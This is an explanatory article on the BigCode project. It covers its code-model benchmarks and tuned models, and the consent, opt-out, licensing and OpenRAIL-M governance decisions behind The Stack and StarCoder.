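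Scores for code models are hard to compare when each laboratory uses its own settings. In December 2022, Ben Allal, Niklas Muennighoff and Leandro von Werra released a shared testing program, the Code LM Evaluation Harness. It prompts a model to write programs, runs them against test cases in isolated containers, and calculates the scores. Later citations also list Logesh Kumar Umapathi and Ben Lipkin as authors. The harness supported HumanEval, DS-1000 and a version of HumanEval translated into other languages, so BigCode could test its own models and its competitors' in the same way.

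Muennighoff then led work on getting StarCoder to follow requests such as "fix this function", which a model trained to continue files doesn't do reliably. Developers usually correct this with instruction tuning, which is further training on examples of requests and good answers. Many took their examples from OpenAI's models, whose terms restrict using their outputs to build competitors.

*OctoPack* (2023) took examples from Git, the system most programmers use to record changes. Each saved change, or commit, contains the code before and after, with a short message describing the change. The message can serve as the instruction and the new code as the answer. StarCoder's training data already included commits in this form, but Muennighoff's team collected far more, 4 TB in 350 languages. The team then kept only the 2 GB, about 0.05%, whose messages read like real instructions.

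The team got its best results by combining these commits with ordinary written conversations. The tuned model, OctoCoder, solved 46.2% of HumanEval's Python problems on the first attempt, compared with 33.6% for StarCoder. The team also wrote a broader test, HumanEvalPack, which covers writing, repairing and explaining code in six languages. OctoCoder was the best permissively licensed model on it but scored below GPT-4. Instruction tuning could make better use of what StarCoder had learned, but the team concluded that further progress would also need stronger base models.

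### StarCoder2 and Terry Yue Zhuo's benchmarks

StarCoder2, the next family of base models, had versions with 3, 7 and 15 billion parameters. Lozhkov and colleagues, with Li as second author, trained them on code from Software Heritage and other material such as code reviews and documentation. The training set had more than 900 billion unique tokens, four times as many as StarCoder's.

The largest StarCoder2 model matched or outperformed CodeLlama-34B, a Meta model more than twice its size. DeepSeekCoder-33B, from the Chinese company DeepSeek, was better at completing code in popular languages, but StarCoder2 was better at mathematics and reasoning about what a program does. The 7-billion-parameter model was disappointing for its size, and the team said it didn't know why.

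By then HumanEval was a poor guide to real programming. Li and colleagues had already described its tasks as simple puzzles, unlike the code most programmers write. Terry Yue Zhuo, who was at Monash University and the Australian research agency CSIRO when StarCoder2 appeared, led two attempts at a better test under the BigCode name. BigCodeBench (2024) has 1,140 tasks that require a model to combine functions from many software libraries. At its release the best models solved about 60% of them, while people solved 97%.

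In BigCodeArena, the newer of the two projects on BigCode's page, users run programs from two models and choose the better result. Human judgement suits websites and games, which can pass every automatic test and still be unpleasant to use.

### What they did next

Ben Allal stayed at Hugging Face and led the SmolLM models. She and Lozhkov are the first two authors of the SmolLM2 paper from February 2025, which describes a largest model with 1.7 billion parameters, trained on about 11 trillion tokens. The team took StarCoder2's training data and used BigCode's StarEncoder, the model behind the detector for private information, to select code with educational value. The stars experiment had failed to do this using popularity, so the team filtered on the code itself.

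By February 2024 Muennighoff had moved to Contextual AI, a company that builds AI systems for businesses, and a year later he was at Stanford University. There he was first author of *s1*, which trained an existing model to reason using only 1,000 chosen questions with worked solutions. When the model began to end its reasoning too early, the researchers added the word "Wait", and it often corrected itself. Like OctoPack, *s1* selected a tiny, good dataset from a much larger one. But its worked solutions came from a Google model, whereas OctoPack had tried to avoid using the outputs of commercial systems.

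Li and Kocetkov were still at ServiceNow Research when StarCoder2 came out in 2024. Li, Kocetkov, Ben Allal and Zhuo all remain on BigCode's member list, which doesn't show where they work now.

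## The people responsible for consent, licensing and governance

While BigCode's engineers cleaned the code and trained the models, another group decided whose code the project could use, how programmers could withdraw theirs, and what people could do with the finished models. Five people stand out in the records of this work: Sean Hughes and Jennifer Robinson of ServiceNow, Carlos Muñoz Ferrandis and Yacine Jernite of Hugging Face, and Jennifer Ding of the Alan Turing Institute, Britain's national institute for data science and AI.

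All five co-authored the Governance Card, and Hughes and Muñoz Ferrandis are its corresponding authors. Hughes and colleagues wrote it to show the public what choices the project had made and to give later open projects an example to adapt.

### The five people

Hughes is the card's first author. He is listed first in the SantaCoder paper's credits for opt-out work, which suggests that he led it. ServiceNow's undated web page for the card gives his title as AI Ecosystem Director in the company's Foundation Models Lab.

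Muñoz Ferrandis was probably the main author of the model licence. BigCode credits 13 co-authors for the StarCoder version and puts him first, in a list that isn't alphabetical. Robinson, who is second, is not an author of the SantaCoder paper, so she may have joined the licensing work only in 2023. Hughes and Jernite are further down.

Before BigCode began, Jernite was first author of a 2022 paper on data governance for language technology. Kocetkov and colleagues cite it for the idea that programmers should have meaningful control over whether their code ends up in a training set. BigCode's opt-out gives programmers a limited form of that control.

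BigCode consulted people at Ding's institute about the opt-out process. She probably helped to arrange this, but the card doesn't name the organisers.

The affiliations of Muñoz Ferrandis, Jernite, Ding and Robinson come from papers published in 2022 and 2023, so they are weak evidence of where the four work in late 2026.

### Choosing code by its licence

BigCode didn't ask programmers before copying their code. It treated a permissive licence, one that lets others copy, change and redistribute code with few conditions, as a sign that the programmer would accept reuse. Hughes and colleagues place this approach between implicit and explicit consent. They concede that many programmers chose their licences before anyone was training large models on code, which is partly why they offered the opt-out.

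To apply the rule, BigCode first had to find each repository's licence. GitHub's activity log listed one for 26.4 million repositories. For the other 110.9 million, the team ran a program that looks for licence files and guesses which licence each contains. The team found no licence for about 82% of all the repositories and left these out, because a programmer who publishes code without a licence keeps all the usual rights over it.

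Kocetkov and colleagues also left out code under the GPL and similar "copyleft" licences, which require anyone who distributes a modified program to share it on the same terms. They did so because supporters of these licences had objected strongly to AI training. But the first release included code under three weaker copyleft licences that the team had mislabelled as permissive. In version 1.1, BigCode removed this code and adopted a list of 193 permissive licences from the Blue Oak Council, a group that classifies licences.

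A file often appears in several repositories with different licences. BigCode kept the file if at least one of those licences was permissive. This rule preserves permissively licensed code that someone copied into a more restricted project, but also lets in restricted code that someone wrongly copied into a permissive one.

### "Am I in The Stack" and the opt-out

The first opt-out process was slow. Programmers had to fill in a form, accept an invitation to a private GitHub repository and open a request there, which a BigCode member then checked by hand. They could withdraw either all of their public repositories or none.

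The lookup tool, "Am I in The Stack", made this easier. A programmer enters a GitHub username and sees which of that user's repositories are in the dataset. The tool links to a prewritten request, which someone already logged in to GitHub can send in two clicks. Programmers can now withdraw particular repositories, as well as their commits and their posts in GitHub discussions.

Only the owner of a repository can withdraw it, so someone who wrote half the code in another person's project cannot. Hughes and colleagues chose this rule to match GitHub's, which also puts the owner in charge. BigCode can confirm automatically that a withdrawal request comes from the owner's account.

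When BigCode accepts a request to remove code, it leaves the code out of the next version of The Stack and keeps a record so that later versions exclude it too. Anyone who downloads the dataset must agree to replace old copies with the newest usable version, under the *Terms of Use for The Stack*.

Ben Allal and colleagues report nine requests by the first cut-off date, covering 299 repositories. BigCode had already excluded 161 of these because they had no permissive licence, and it removed the other 138. The paper gives the cut-off as 31 October 2022, four days after the dataset's release, but Kocetkov and colleagues give it on the dataset's web page as 15 November, the day the lookup tool appeared. Either way, few programmers could have known by then that the dataset contained their code, so the nine requests don't show how many objected.

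By the time BigCode processed StarCoder's training data in early 2023, 44 people had opted out. That is a tiny number for a dataset drawn from millions of repositories, but it reflects how many people knew they could opt out as much as how many objected. The public list of requests later grew to more than 1,700.

BigCode planned to update the dataset every three months, and at first it roughly kept to this. Version 1.2, released in March 2023, left out code whose owners had opted out by 9 February. The cut-off for version 1.3 was 29 July 2026, according to the dataset card by Kocetkov and colleagues. The Stack v2 had its own updates in between, but someone who opted out of the original dataset in spring 2023 had to wait more than three years for a version that left out their code.

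### Asking programmers what they thought

Between January and March 2023, members of BigCode discussed the process with 50 people, through interviews and two public workshops at Open Data Day and the Mozilla Festival. Some of the 50 came from the Alan Turing Institute and The Turing Way, a community that writes a guide to good research practice. Both groups had material in The Stack.

The participants thought it was better to know about the use of their code and to have a choice. Most felt neutral or positive about training on permissively licensed code, and all liked the lookup tool. Nobody interviewed wanted to opt out.

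This feedback is useful for assessing the tool but is poor evidence of what programmers in general think. People who attend events about open data probably favour sharing more than most. The participants came mainly from North America and Europe, which Li and colleagues acknowledge as a limit, and some were research scientists or community managers rather than software engineers. They were also talking to members of the project they were judging.

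BigCode asked the people who filled in its first opt-out form why they were opting out. Some wanted an opt-in system, and some thought it unfair to use their work without paying them. Others feared legal trouble if a model's output could be traced to them, thought their code was too poor to learn from, or had left personal information in it. Hughes and colleagues don't say how many people gave each reason.

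### Objections to the opt-out

BigCode's main answer to the demand for opt-in is that explicit consent is difficult to obtain at this scale, as Li and colleagues write. That explains why the project didn't ask for consent, but it won't persuade a programmer who thinks that silence isn't consent. The organisers have even less to offer programmers who want payment. They gave away the dataset and the models, but companies can sell products built on them, and ServiceNow itself uses the models commercially.

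Another problem is that an opt-out applies only to the repositories a programmer owns, while permissive and copyleft licences both allow other people to copy the code into their own. BigCode's rule for files with several licences makes this worse, because one surviving copy in a permissive repository is enough to keep a file in the dataset. Li et al. and Hughes et al. both admit the problem and call for better tools.

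Removing code from a dataset also does not change a model already trained on it. Hughes and colleagues describe removing specific information from trained weights as an unsolved technical problem. BigCode therefore tried to remove personal information before training, but it had no equivalent protection for people who objected after training.

In *Legal issue(s)*, a complaint posted on the second dataset's Hugging Face page, the developer arborelia objected that Hugging Face was still distributing version 2.0.1, which contained the developer's repositories, after removing them from version 2.1. StarCoder2 was also trained on the older version, as the lookup tool's text confirms. Arborelia considered this a breach of the rule that users must update. The rule's wording covers copies of the dataset, not models trained on them, so it probably doesn't support the complaint about StarCoder2. The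 dispute still shows that opting out achieves little after a model has been trained.

The Stack v3, which Hugging Face released in 2026, keeps the opt-out but weakens the licence filter that comes before it. *Fresh Data for Coding Models* reports that the team excluded files with non-permissive licences but kept files for which it found no licence, although the public has no right to reuse such files. Developers who wrote those files have not indicated that they agree to reuse, so opting out is their only protection. The first Stack had excluded most repositories because no licence was found for them.

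### The claim about attribution

According to Hughes and colleagues, BigCode kept only code whose licence doesn't require crediting the author. They explain that a model can't reliably identify which training files its output came from, so nobody can guarantee that authors are credited.

But the statement is wrong, because the most common licence in The Stack, MIT, requires anyone who copies the code to keep the author's copyright notice. Apache 2.0 and the common BSD licences have similar conditions. Kocetkov and colleagues' list of licences for version 1.1 also includes four versions of CC-BY (Creative Commons Attribution) and a licence called BSD-3-Clause-Attribution. For The Stack v2, Lozhkov and colleagues list one called "cern-attribution-1995".

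About 18.9 million repositories had one of the most frequently detected permissive licences. Only about 670,000 of them, under 4%, used the Unlicense or CC0, which require no credit. If BigCode had followed the rule the card describes, it would have had to discard nearly all of its data.

The card also contradicts its own instruction, a page earlier, that users of The Stack follow the original licences, "including attribution clauses when required". The statement may have been intended as an aim, or it may reflect confusion between attribution and copyleft. The Turing Way has since repeated the error in a case study based on the card.

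BigCode gave users two tools for finding the source of copied code. A quick check compares a model's output with a compact index of 50-character strings from the training data. If it finds a match, the user can run a full search for the original file and its licence. The quick check sometimes reports false matches, and neither tool separates protected code from the routine lines that everyone writes.

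These tools help careful users, but using them is optional. In *Opt out of HuggingFace's "The Stack"*, a 2026 discussion on the forum of the Linux distribution NixOS, one developer argued that leaving licence checks to the dataset's users was reason enough to opt out. Permissive licences allow reuse, but on conditions that usually include giving credit.

### What OpenRAIL-M permits and forbids

BigCode released its models under OpenRAIL-M, a type of licence whose name is short for "Open Responsible AI License" and "Model". Under the StarCoder version, anyone can use, change and share the model, and sell products based on it, without paying. BigCode claims no rights over the code the model generates.

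In return, users accept 14 restrictions. They may not use the model to break the law, write malware or harass people. They may not use it for fully automated decisions in law enforcement or asylum cases, or to replace a doctor's advice. Many have little to do with programming, but BigCode kept them because people could retrain the model for other tasks. A restriction on unlabelled machine-generated content is more relevant to programming, because a company that sells a coding assistant must tell its users that a model wrote the code.

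Anyone who shares the model must pass on the restrictions, provide a copy of the licence, keep the existing notices and documentation, and document their own changes to at least the same standard. Offering the model through a website counts as sharing. The definition of a modified model is broad enough to include a new model trained on StarCoder's output, even if it contains none of StarCoder's weights.

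SantaCoder had an interim version of the licence, BigCode's *CodeML OpenRAIL-M 0.1*, which required companies to pass on "at minimum" the same restrictions. The StarCoder version lets them use different wording if it achieves the same purpose, for example in product documentation that a sales contract refers to. This flexibility is a large part of what Li and colleagues mean by calling the later licence "more commercially viable". They also describe sharing documentation as one of its aims.

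The SantaCoder version of the licence already banned malware. BigCode had added that ban to an earlier licence from BigScience, and had removed the requirement to make reasonable efforts to use the latest version of a model. People who download StarCoder therefore don't have to keep it up to date, although people who download The Stack must update their copies. This is convenient for companies, but it means that anyone can keep using a model trained on a programmer's code after that programmer has opted out.

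### The dispute over use restrictions

Muñoz Ferrandis argued for these licences in a 2022 article for the OECD, an intergovernmental organisation that publishes principles for AI. In its title, he calls them "a practical tool for implementing the OECD Principles for Trustworthy AI". They are attractive for this purpose because the principles aren't legally binding, while a licence is a contract that is distributed with the model. The OECD now lists the StarCoder licence in its catalogue of tools as the *BigCode OpenRAIL-M License Agreement*.

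BigCode adds that a model's creators should do what they can to prevent harm while still releasing the model openly. A contract can also set the same limits everywhere, even in countries whose laws don't forbid a particular misuse.

The main objection is that a model with such limits isn't open source. The Open Source Initiative, which maintains the usual definition, doesn't accept restrictions on how people use software. BigCode concedes this, and Li and colleagues call their models "open-access" instead.

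A company that builds StarCoder into a product has to put the license's use restrictions into its own contracts and decide what they mean, whereas with open-source software it normally doesn't have to worry about what its customers will do. Some of the restrictions are vague, such as the ban on using the model to "disparage" others. BigCode admits that it is hard to write rules that are neither too general nor too narrow, and that its list doesn't cover every harmful use.

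It is also doubtful whether anyone can enforce the licence. BigCode reserves the right to restrict a user who breaks it, "remotely or otherwise", but acknowledges that the model has no mechanism for this. To stop someone misusing a downloaded copy in private, BigCode would have to find out and then go to court.

Malware is the hardest case. BigCode removed 654 files that a scanner had flagged as unsafe, but Li and colleagues accept that StarCoder might still be able to write malware, and they cite the licence as a safeguard. Criminals can ignore the licence, so it is more likely to influence businesses that have lawyers and a reputation to protect. That is useful, but much less so than preventing misuse.

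Such licences spread quickly at first. In 2023, BigCode described a "proliferation" of them since BLOOM's licence the year before, although it included OpenAI's usage policies and Meta's LLaMA licence, which are much less open. StarCoder2 used OpenRAIL-M in 2024.

Since then, several prominent developers have released models without use restrictions. Hugging Face released SmolLM2 under the Apache 2.0 licence, and DeepSeek chose the MIT licence for its R1 model in January 2025. The licence for The Stack v3 requires credit but has no list of forbidden uses. Anyone can still adopt or adapt OpenRAIL-M, but in 2025 and 2026 it doesn't look like the standard its authors may have hoped for.

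### Answering to the public

Members of the core team also presented BigCode to the European Parliament's innovation lab on 1 February 2023 and answered its questions. The Governance Card misdates the meeting to 2022, almost eight months before the project's launch. But it lists the meeting between events of December 2022 and spring 2023, and the ID of the Twitter post it cites encodes a posting time on the morning of 1 February 2023. Hughes and colleagues present such meetings as a way to inform policymakers, and don't claim that this one changed any policy.

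The card is probably the group's most useful contribution to public accountability. It gives costs, pay rates, electricity use and reasons for decisions, which companies usually keep private. Its mistakes about dates are harmless, but its mistake about attribution matters because a programmer could rely on it when deciding whether to opt out. Outsiders could find that mistake only because BigCode had published its list of licences.

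Stanford CRFM's *BigCode/HuggingFace/ServiceNow* (2024), part of an index that scores AI developers on transparency, gave StarCoder the point for disclosing the size of its training data. The index measures what developers disclose, so a developer can score well even if programmers' objections about consent are all valid.
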